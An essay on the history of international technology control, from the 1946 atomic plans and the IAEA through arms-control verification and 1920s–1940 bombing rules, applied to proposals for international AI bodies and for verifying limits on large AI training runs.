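The United States came closer to giving up its atomic monopoly than any power at Geneva had come to giving up its bombers. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace the idea of giving up the monopoly through a series of official plans. In September 1944 two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb almost five years after that warning. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, took a hard line at first, but he accepted a cooperative plan late in 1945 after realising that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviet Union.

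The most detailed plan was the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department. They thought inspections alone would not work, because the same plants and materials could serve peaceful or military purposes. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own all uranium and carry out every dangerous activity itself. An inspector who found a national uranium mine would not have to determine its purpose, because no state would be allowed to have one. Nobody could make a bomb without uranium, however much they knew, so this form of control would not depend on secrecy. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, that was what Oppenheimer wanted.

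The consultants also planned for the scheme's collapse. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain too much if governments seized the plants on their territory. Part of the plan was technically wrong, because the authority was to supply national power stations with "denatured" material that nobody could use in weapons, and no such material existed.

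Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, changed the plan before presenting it in June. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with his own plan a few days later.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | Owned by the authority | Left to private industry, with licences or inspection | Left to states |
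| First steps | Creation of the authority, then a phased American handover | A survey of Soviet resources | Destruction of all atomic bombs within three months |
| Violations | Openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly by atomic attack | Penalties under each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not addressed | No veto on atomic matters | Veto kept |

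The Soviet Union objected most visibly to losing its veto in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto mattered less than either side claimed, because the only real punishment for a great power was war, and a vote could not start or prevent one. The order of steps in Baruch's plan was a more serious problem, because the Soviet Union would have revealed secret information about its resources while the United States kept its bombs and could still withdraw without losing much. Gromyko shifted the risk to the United States by asking it to disarm first.

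In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. By then the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and both had continued their bomb programmes during the talks. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949.

ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, concludes in *Cold War to Code War* that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. The Soviet Union did resist in 1946, but the plan's terms also gave it ordinary strategic reasons to refuse. Better terms might not have been enough, since Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined by mistrust and by conflicts elsewhere in the world. Lilienthal himself gave up on the idea. In 1963 lectures quoted in Zaidi's book, he said that he and others had been so obsessed with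 the bomb's power that they looked for a "Grand Solution" and turned many separate military and political problems into one.

### The narrower agency

President Eisenhower proposed a much less ambitious body in 1953, which began work in 1957 as the IAEA. States kept their own reactors and uranium. The agency helps them use nuclear energy and carries out inspections, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty later greatly expanded. If a state breaks its obligations, the agency can report it to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies.

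Oppenheimer's consultants would have considered this inadequate, but Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, count the IAEA and the non-proliferation regime among the most successful cases of international technology governance. They credit this success to the agency's technical skill and politically independent staff. In 2003 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, contradicted the United States by telling the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. His independence made the report credible, but the report did not stop the invasion.

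### When governments will consider drastic plans

Zaidi and Dafoe identify two conditions that can turn a seemingly naive scheme into official policy: a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in international affairs. In 1946 the public and officials expected atomic weapons to destroy cities in any future war. They had just lived through a terrible war and believed that normal politics had failed. Governments were also creating the United Nations and other institutions, and the scientists who had built the bomb organised to support international control.

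AI today meets these conditions only in part. Some leading AI scientists and company heads warn of catastrophe. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI accidents are harder to picture than an atomic explosion, and that a new technology may not cause a visible disaster before governments have to decide. The Hugging Face breach exposed some private data but caused nothing like the visible destruction of Hiroshima. No recent world war has discredited ordinary diplomacy either.

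They mention two other differences that make an agreement on AI harder. Companies already earn large sums from AI, whereas early nuclear technology had little proven commercial value. Additional nuclear weapons also become less useful once a state has a secure second strike, but nobody has identified a similar point for AI. A state leading in AI would therefore give up more under an agreement, and for longer.

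Proposals for international ownership of aviation and of atomic energy both failed, but these failures are not independent evidence that international ownership can never work. Zaidi's history shows that the atomic proposals grew out of the aviation ones and shared many of their assumptions.

### Four models for AI

Proposals for international bodies on AI follow four main precedents. The table's judgements about the drawbacks of following each precedent are inferences from the proposals and the history.

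| Model | Precedent | What the leading states would give up | What other states would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly on dangerous development | Atomic Development Authority | Their own frontier projects | The right to start one |
| Inspecting agency | IAEA | Secrecy about large data centres; training above agreed limits | The same, though few have much to inspect |
| Joint laboratory | CERN, the European physics laboratory founded in 1954 | Money, staff and sole use of the results | Money and staff, in return for access |
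| Standards body | ICAO | Some freedom to write their own civil rules | The same |

The most drastic arrangement is a monopoly on dangerous development. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) think governments should reconsider it because it would require less invasive monitoring than limits on many national projects. The reasoning is the same as for uranium mines in 1946. If only one project in the world may train the most powerful AI models, any other training run of that size is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that national sovereignty might suffer and conclude that it is too soon to say which arrangement is most feasible.

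The leading states might accept international ownership because they fear losing control of their own systems, or because they expect their lead to disappear soon anyway, as Bush and Conant did. But AI makes the order of the steps even harder to settle than it was in 1946, because a government that handed over its best model could secretly keep a copy. Spreading the facilities among several countries would also offer less protection, because a government that seized a data centre with a finished model inside could start using it almost at once, whereas one that seized a uranium plant would still have had to build bombs.

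Supporters of an inspecting agency have gone furthest in drafting treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a full treaty text under which governments would locate existing AI chips and bring them under monitoring in stages. In If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an international body would have to authorise any development above set limits, and unauthorised work would be presumed to be aimed at superintelligence. This is stricter than the IAEA, which does not decide whether a country may build a reactor. Guerreschi leads a small coalition, named after the Baruch Plan, trying to persuade people with influence over President Trump to support a treaty. The narrower limit on military computing that Fujimoto and Benz suggested in 2026 would also need inspectors. These proposals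 come from researchers and campaigners, not governments.

The IAEA is a misleading precedent for what such a treaty would require of the United States and China. The five recognised nuclear powers accept only limited inspections, voluntarily, so the United States could support the agency with little constraint on its own arsenal. An AI agency that inspected the most dangerous projects would have to start with American and Chinese ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. *Silicon Sovereigns* says there is no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA, and notes that the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not mention an AI agency.

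The leading states would accept a joint laboratory more readily if only allies could join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a US-led partnership with allied governments and companies. The Manhattan Project is a closer precedent than CERN, which publishes its results and does no military work. Britain had started the first serious bomb programme but lacked the resources to continue it, so it sent its experts to the United States and became a junior partner. In 1946 Congress cut off the exchange of atomic information, and Britain had to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Allies considering a joint AI project would want firmer guarantees of access. The project would still strengthen the United States and its allies against China without limiting the rivalry between them.

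Standards bodies require the least of the leading states, and several already exist. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports proposals for new global bodies modelled on ICAO and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but says that within a year the search for a single institution had faded and many experts expected a set of overlapping ones. The Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France proposed and which began work in 2020, illustrates how little governments may concede. Backovsky and Bryson, one of whom served as an expert for the partnership, report that the Trump administration insisted on excluding the development of high-level norms. The partnership's terms also rule out work on national defence.

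ICAO can rely on airlines' need to land in other countries. AI companies have no such need because they can sell a model abroad over the internet, so an AI standards body would depend on governments barring companies that ignored its rules from their markets.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) mostly follows the standards model, although it puts more emphasis on sharing technology than on rules. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 and warned of an AI monopoly. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* describes his offer of training, research partnerships and open-source models to developing countries.

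Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. WAICO operates outside the UN system, though the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). A council of members will take decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. By August the members included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran, but no country from the European Union or the G7 group of rich democracies had joined, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

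Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China was the first country to ratify the WAICO agreement. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports 38 signatories and says that Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November. It says the agreement itself took effect on the same date, so it is unclear whether WAICO now legally exists for all its members or whether the date applies only to Russia.

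Members give up very little by joining. Many have limited AI industries and hope to gain access to Chinese technology. That hope is reasonable, because *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) observes that many of the societies that could benefit most may lack the infrastructure and training to use advanced systems. China gains customers and influence over standards. SESEC, a European project that follows standards in China, compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards. The United States has no obvious reason to join a body headquartered in Shanghai. However, the United States and China announced a separate AI dialogue in September 2026, which The Business Times' *Waico* describes as a practical effort to build guardrails around their technology contest.

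WAICO's three priorities are building members' AI skills, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the United Nations. None of them concerns weapons. An Iranian official tried to raise the subject at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that he blamed American and Israeli use of AI for the deaths of 168 pupils at a school in Minab and called for action against the military use of AI. Iran formally proposed a department of AI ethics.

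## Verifying limits on warheads, aircraft and computing

WAICO requires so little of its members that nobody needs to check whether they comply. A treaty that limited military AI would need checks, and those could be dangerous for the countries that accepted them. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles may also learn how best to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to limiting weapons is that a state has to reveal enough to show its rival that it is complying, but not so much that the rival can exploit it.

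### The trade-off between transparency and security

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to prevent this. The second state makes concessions in their wider dispute for as long as it sees no sign of arming. If it catches the first state trying, or the new weapons appear, the concessions stop. Leaving out the discount that both states apply to the future, the first state keeps its promise if

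[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the other state can offer for compliance, G is what the new weapons would be worth, and k is the cost of trying to get them.

In an invented example, λ is 0.1, S is 20 and k is 2. Monitoring then has to catch a third of attempts in each period if the weapons are worth 100, and 89 per cent if they are worth 200.

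The monitored state also has to be safe. Beyond some level of openness, the monitoring state learns so much that it would gain more by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the agreement. Suppose that in the example this happens once monitoring can catch half of all attempts to cheat. The states can then agree to give up the weapon worth 100 but not the one worth 200.

The model predicts an agreement without inspections when spies and satellites already reveal enough about compliance. When they don't, it predicts an agreement with inspections if inspectors would learn little of military value beyond what they came to check, and no agreement if they would learn too much. If inspections revealed only what inspectors came to check, some agreement would always be possible, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect.

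Between the world wars, governments limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open shipyard. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors in factories and depots, and the British Admiralty feared that they would discover how far Britain's stocks of war material had run down. One minister called this the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortages, it would have had less reason to trust Britain's promise of help against Germany.

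Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him, so he had good reason to fear what the inspectors might pass on. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

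Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they examine account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This share indicates how important their cases are, but it does not measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Hitler, for example, would probably have rearmed under any inspection scheme.

### Counting warheads

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept, and that neither came from an expert in seismology. The treaty they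 signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where verification would have required inspections. Both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

Satellites made the first limits on long-range missiles possible. Under the 1972 agreements, each side counted the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite. Satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so the agreements limited launchers instead. Both sides then fitted more warheads to each missile.

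The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles covered smaller, mobile weapons that satellites could lose track of. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own weapons factories. The two sides agreed on narrower inspections. At one Soviet missile factory, the Americans installed a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type, without revealing details of permitted ones. According to Coe and Vaynman, such inspections persuaded both governments that the risk to their secrets was small.

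New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. They told each other how many they had and where, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted the objects on its front end, which the hosts had covered to hide their design. Inspections stopped in March 2020, during the pandemic, and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty limit on the two largest nuclear arsenals.

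Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how well verification systems had worked for treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting the two superpowers' arsenals, and bans on nuclear testing. For each type of treaty, the strongest system in wide use has had no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Earlier, weaker systems did fail. The IAEA used to focus on facilities that states declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb at undeclared sites while inspections continued. Governments then gave the agency more power to look for secret sites.

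A record of no known failures is limited evidence of compliance, because it leaves out undetected violations. Detecting a violation also does not guarantee that a state will return to compliance. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of developing a missile banned by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

### Counting aircraft

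By the end of the Cold War, governments could also limit aircraft by number. In November 1990, 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It allowed each alliance 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals, and set similar ceilings for tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery.

The negotiators counted aeroplanes armed and equipped for combat and listed the existing models by name, whereas the Allies in 1922 had defined military aircraft for Germany by speed or load. Airliners did not count. Training jets that could carry weapons were harder to classify, but states could leave some of them out of the count if they removed the equipment for using weapons and let others check.

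Each state reported every year what it had and where. Inspectors could then arrive at short notice and count what was there. During the main period of reductions, a state had to accept about one inspection a year for every ten units and sites it had declared, with higher quotas for a few months before and after. The hosts could cover sensitive equipment.

By the end of 1995 the members had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment, mostly tanks, vehicles and guns. NATO started with fewer combat aircraft than its ceiling allowed, so former Warsaw Pact countries made most of the cuts in aircraft. Before signing, the Soviet Union had also moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the treaty's area.

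The same two alliances had begun talks on troop cuts in central Europe in 1973, but in about fifteen years they never agreed on how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had. The timing suggests that they succeeded so quickly in 1990 because of political change rather than better methods of counting. Mikhail Gorbachev had announced large withdrawals in December 1988, the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell the following year, and Germany reunited a few weeks before the signing. With the main political quarrel nearly settled, neither side expected to fight the other soon, so inspectors at an air base were probably less of a threat. This inference fits a 2026 book by Vaynman, which finds that domestic upheaval can lead adversaries who expect deception to risk an agreement with intensive inspections.

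Not every agreement requires a settlement. States have also managed arms control in tense periods, according to an article in War on the Rocks that covers more than relations between Washington and Moscow. But a treaty that opened air bases across most of Europe to inspectors would have been hard to imagine in 1983.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe broke down when the political settlement behind it did, although inspectors could still count aircraft. Its ceilings applied to two alliances, and one of them, the Warsaw Pact, dissolved in 1991. A 1999 revision gave each country its own ceiling, but NATO's members refused to ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, and NATO's members then suspended theirs.

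Neither the United States nor Russia normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so an inspector who counted the weapons on board would have found none, and counting those in storage would have been far more intrusive. New START therefore counted each deployed nuclear bomber as one warhead. A B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so 40 B-52s would count as 40 warheads but could carry 800.

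Both governments knew the figure was wrong but accepted it, partly because bombers take hours to reach their targets and are poor weapons for a surprise attack. The United States also removed the nuclear equipment from some bombers so they no longer counted, and Russia complained that it could not confirm the changes were permanent. Anyone designing limits on AI has a similar choice between counting what inspectors can see, such as chips, and trying to measure what matters more, such as a model's abilities.

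### Counting chips and watching data centres

Baker was fairly optimistic about verifying limits on AI, but only for training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips, and only if governments prepared first. He compared the likely obstacles with those that nuclear negotiators had overcome. States might not want to disclose where their data centres are, but the superpowers had disclosed the locations of their nuclear bases. By his rough calculation, inspecting data centres would cost about the same as inspecting nuclear facilities, or less. The lack of precedents would be less of a problem if states began with a small, incomplete verification system, since all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones.

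He thought two preparations were essential. Engineers had to develop secure, affordable ways of checking chips without exposing the owner's secrets. Governments had to set up an initial system, with enough legal authority to close its gaps quickly if they later wanted to. He also noted that states treated AI security as a low priority and would probably tolerate less cost and disruption for it than they had for nuclear weapons.

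Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divided the work in two. Inspectors need to confirm that known data centres did what their owners say they did, and that nobody is hiding others. The paper describes six largely separate ways of doing this:

- security features inside the chips, which record what they do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
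- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

The first three need technology that engineers have mostly not yet built or tested against a determined cheat. States could begin the last three fairly soon, though how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

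An inventory of chips has to start with a reliable count, which would be difficult to get. If China left a twentieth of its smuggled chips off its declaration, the undeclared chips would be equivalent to about 33,000 H100s on Epoch AI's median estimate, roughly the number needed for a ninety-day training run of 10²⁶ operations. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in South Africa, where they had to reconstruct years of uranium production from old records, but there are far fewer uranium plants than places that could house a few thousand chips.

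Watching a known data centre is easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes checking everything that enters or leaves a site, as inspectors did at missile factories, and installing cameras to check that nobody adds, removes or alters chips. It estimates that states could get the monitoring of entrances and exits working in less than two years, because data centres already have fences and cameras.

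The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further and would keep inspectors on site continuously. It would also slow the connections between chips. Large training runs need fast connections because the chips constantly exchange results, but chips answering users' questions can often work with much slower connections. Slowing them would physically limit what the chips could be used for, a little like removing a bomber's nuclear equipment, though it would also restrict some legitimate work.

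### Checking what the chips did

Cameras cannot show whether a chip is training a new model or running an existing one for customers (inference). Several studies from 2026 tried to distinguish the two from outside, mostly by measuring electricity use.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the current flowing into a single chip and trained a program to recognise its patterns. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings from the chips' own sensors. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead recorded what the permitted work looked like and flagged anything that differed from it, so the method needed no examples of cheating.

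Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied the power use of a whole data centre. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm that inference does not produce.

| Study | Tested on | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
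| Gargiulo and Kulp | A real chip | 97% accuracy, including on kinds of model new to the program | Caught only 48–88% of one disguised form of training, until a second test raised this to at least 98% |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of real chip | 98% accuracy | Fell to 43% against one disguise; relies on sensors in the operator's own hardware |
| Kimpson | One real chip | Caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds | Fails if the operator corrupts the original recording |
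| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | Caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs | The best disguise escaped a day's monitoring in up to 13% of runs |

These demonstrations are real but limited. Kimpson's test model had 168 million parameters, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more, and the operator in his tests did not change its evasion methods after seeing how the detector worked. Corruption of the recording used to set the alarm level is a serious problem. In one test, hiding about 90 seconds of training in that half-hour recording made the system miss all of one kind of hidden training. The system also raised no false alarms, so an inspector would have seen nothing wrong.

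The study of whole data centres used no measurements from a real one, but it suggests that hiding training would take much more computing. In small experiments, the most effective disguise required roughly two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model. A cheat who had to use that much would need a larger data centre, which is easier to find.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking the data instead of the electricity. An inspector's device would make a coded record of all traffic in and out of a data centre, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The proposal does not cover undeclared data centres.

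Distinguishing training from inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the boundary is weakening because developers increasingly improve a model's answers by using more computing power while it runs. None of these methods shows whether the work is military. A model that selects targets can produce the same power readings as one that sorts insurance claims. Power readings also do not show whether an officer approved a strike, so they would not help check Trump and Xi's promise to keep humans in charge of military AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it will carry out that promise.

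Power meters have an advantage under Coe and Vaynman's theory because they can provide some evidence about compliance without exposing the code. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory had a similar advantage. Vaynman and Volpe assumed that the evidence lay deep inside the software when they predicted that AI would be almost impossible to limit, and outside measurements may partly avoid that problem. Commercial data centres also hold fewer military secrets than an air base.

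However, they hold the weights of valuable models, and a thief needs only one copy. Daley adds that better AI will extract more from any measurement, including things inspectors were not supposed to learn. This is already a practical concern, as Gargiulo and Kulp cite research on working out a model's design from a chip's electromagnetic emissions. A meter that seems harmless when two governments sign a treaty may be usable for spying five years later.

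### How many sites to inspect

Suppose that a country declares 100 data centres, that five of them are breaking the rules, and that inspectors choose ten at random. The chance that they miss all five is

(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.58

Ten visits therefore reach at least one violator about 42 per cent of the time. Ten is close to the yearly rate of visits under the European treaty during its reductions.

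| Violators among 100 declared sites | Sites visited | Chance of reaching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 5 | 10 | 42% |
| 5 | 20 | 68% |
| 20 | 10 | 90% |

Inspectors are more likely to find cheating the longer it lasts. If cheating continues at the same five sites and the inspectors draw a new sample each year, their chance of having visited at least one of those sites rises to 80 per cent after three years and 93 per cent after five. Those odds would be reassuring for a treaty on tanks, but a dangerous training run might finish in three months.

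The calculation assumes that an inspector who visits a violator always recognises the violation. If inspectors recognise it only half the time, the 42 per cent falls to about 23 per cent. The calculation also assumes that every violator is on the list. A government that wanted to cheat would do better to build an undeclared data centre, which random visits to declared sites would never find. Iraq evaded the IAEA by using undeclared sites. Finding such sites takes satellites, spies, defectors, or records of where chips and electricity have gone.

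Inspections can still make that kind of cheating harder. If a country cannot safely use its declared data centres, it has to buy chips, power equipment and cooling for a secret one, and employ people who might reveal it.

### Verification or denial

Dodge and Hochberg consider meaningful verification "almost impossible" against a hostile government. They argue that nobody can inspect or cap the chip-hours, model weights, skilled engineers and electricity that decide the competition. They also expect cheating to be one-sided, because American courts and companies would enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. China is behind in chips and the best models, so in their view it would gain most from slowing everyone down. They add that during the Cold War the side that cheated learned more about the restricted weapons than the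 side that complied.

They would instead have the United States and its allies cut off China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from chips, chipmaking machines, cloud computing, software and skilled people, which would not require those governments' agreement. They cite estimates that Western control over these inputs could last another five to ten years, and think ten is achievable with good policy.

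Their warning about one-sided compliance is serious, but independent inspection exists for this reason, because states can't trust their rivals' courts. Their stronger argument is that finding a violation achieves nothing unless someone is willing to act on it, which the Allies were not when Germany rearmed.

They are probably right that nobody can inspect weights or engineers, but the claim is harder to accept for chip-hours. Chips run in buildings that draw power, and the experiments with meters suggest that outsiders can learn something about how the owner uses them. Denying China chips also requires verification, as the dummy servers in the smuggling case suggest, and American export officers lack the access that a treaty could give them. Denial also does not limit what China does with the chips it already has or makes for itself.

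The best answer to Dodge and Hochberg is that monitoring may be good enough even if it misses small violations, as long as a violation has to be large to be dangerous. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter far more when the other side has none. New START could tolerate an inaccurate count of bombers because no plausible error would have let either side escape retaliation.

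Some violations of AI limits would require large computing sites, at least for now. The chips, servers and cooling for a ninety-day run of 10²⁶ operations would draw roughly 45 megawatts. A government would struggle to hide such a site from satellites and from everyone who supplied it or worked there. Baker and colleagues therefore confine their scheme to projects that use thousands of chips for months. They also warn that even a perfectly verifiable rule may not prevent the danger that led states to adopt it.

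As training methods improve, a serious violation requires fewer chips. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, the chips needed for the same capability would fit in an ordinary office building after three years. Verification based on size also would not detect a drone's guidance software or a stolen copy of a finished model. It could support an agreement on the largest training runs for some years, and the parties would need to use that time to develop better verification methods.

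*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that verification could let the United States and China cooperate on more of the risks that cross borders. Daley describes a modest first step in which the two countries would tell each other in advance about any training run above a certain size and let a joint body compare the declarations with records from the chips. Neither would have to stop training. Because such an agreement only gives warning, an undetected violation would do the other side less harm than it would under a cap. Daley thinks both governments might accept it if neither expected a small lead to last. A government that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival.

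## Rules for aerial bombing and autonomous weapons

Governments can avoid much of the difficulty of inspection by limiting how armed forces use a weapon rather than whether they own it. Most arms control for aircraft took this form. The bombing of a city can be detected without inspecting factories. But a rule on use has to work during a war, when governments have the strongest reasons to break it.

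### From balloons to the draft rules of 1923

The Hague declaration of 1899 prohibited "the launching of projectiles and explosives from balloons", or by similar new methods, for five years. The conference had considered a permanent ban, but William Crozier, an American delegate, persuaded it to set a time limit. He argued that balloonists could not yet steer or aim and would kill civilians by chance, whereas better aircraft might one day hit decisive points accurately and shorten wars. The declaration applied only if every country fighting in a war had accepted it. Britain and the United States renewed it in 1907, but several other powers did not, so it had no force in the First World War.

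The 1907 conference also revised the rules of land war, which already banned the bombardment of undefended towns. Delegates added the words "by whatever means" so that the ban covered aircraft. The rule made sense for armies, which can march into an undefended town without shelling it. Aircraft cannot occupy a town, and most of the places airmen wanted to bomb were far behind the front. Governments could also argue that a garrison or a few anti-aircraft guns made a whole city "defended", so a government that tried to protect its people from bombers gave the enemy a legal excuse to bomb them. Lamberth and Scharre say the drafters failed to foresee how weak air defences would be, so a city could be legally defended but almost helpless.

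In the winter of 1922–23, lawyers from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands met at The Hague and drafted a rule based on the target instead. The draft prohibited bombing meant to terrorise civilians, and allowed bombing "only when directed at a military objective", such as troops, depots, important arms factories or railways in military use. Crews would have been forbidden to attack such a target if they could not hit it without bombing civilians indiscriminately. No government ratified the draft, which would have outlawed much of what Trenchard and other believers in strategic bombing hoped to achieve.

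Politicians still borrowed from it. In June 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that bombers must not attack civilians deliberately, must aim at military targets they could identify, and must take reasonable care to spare civilians nearby. On 1 September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the governments going to war not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, as long as their enemies also refrained. Britain, France and Germany agreed.

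### How restraint ended in 1940

Lamberth and Scharre give the popular account of what followed. Britain and Germany at first bombed only military targets. In August 1940 German crews strayed off course and bombed central London, Britain retaliated against Berlin, and Hitler launched the Blitz. The account describes a general way for a rule on use to fail:

1. The limit depends on what a crew was aiming at, which people on the ground cannot know.
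2. A crew makes a mistake, and its victims see a deliberate attack.
3. Their government responds in kind, to punish the enemy or satisfy its own public.
4. The other government calls this response the first real violation and drops its own limits.

The restraint between Britain and Germany did not protect Poland, whose towns Germany bombed from the first day of the war. On 25 September 1939 German aircraft dropped more than 500 tons of bombs on Warsaw. On 14 May 1940 they destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and killed about 850 people while officers were negotiating the city's surrender. Polish and Dutch troops were defending both cities, so Germany could claim that the 1907 rule allowed the attacks. Neither country could do the same to a German city.

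British bombers also attacked targets in German towns well before August. They raided Mönchengladbach on the night of 11 May, three days before the attack on Rotterdam, and on 15 May the War Cabinet approved attacks on oil plants and railways east of the Rhine. In *The Bombing War* (2013), the historian Richard Overy attributes this change more to the crisis in the land battle for France than to anything German bombers had done.

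The British crews had orders to aim at military targets, but they flew at night and often could not find them. An official study in 1941 found that only about a third of the crews credited with attacking their target had come within five miles of it. People in German towns could not tell that the bombs that hit their streets had been meant for a railway yard.

Mistakes alone did not end the restraint. On 10 May 1940, German crews who thought they were over France bombed the German city of Freiburg and killed 57 people, and German propaganda blamed the Allies. On 15 August, German aircraft struck Croydon, on the edge of London, although Hitler had forbidden attacks on London. They killed more than 60 people, but Britain did not bomb Berlin in return.

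Britain responded differently to the bombs of 24 August because they fell on central London. Churchill had told his air minister in July that he wanted to be able to hit Berlin the day after any such raid. British bombers reached Berlin the next night and did little damage, but a second raid a few days later killed about ten people. On 4 September Hitler promised in a speech to wipe out British cities. Three days later more than 300 German bombers attacked London and killed over 400 people.

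German commanders had other reasons to attack London. They were preparing an invasion and expected a threat to the capital to force Britain's remaining fighters into battle. They wrongly believed that few were left. Overy gives these plans more weight than the raids on Berlin. The accident of 24 August probably affected the timing of the Blitz and certainly gave Hitler a public justification. Even without the accident, the restraint would probably not have lasted, because Britain was already bombing German towns and Germany had military reasons to bomb London. By February 1942, British orders had made the morale of German civilians, particularly industrial workers, the main target of the bombing.

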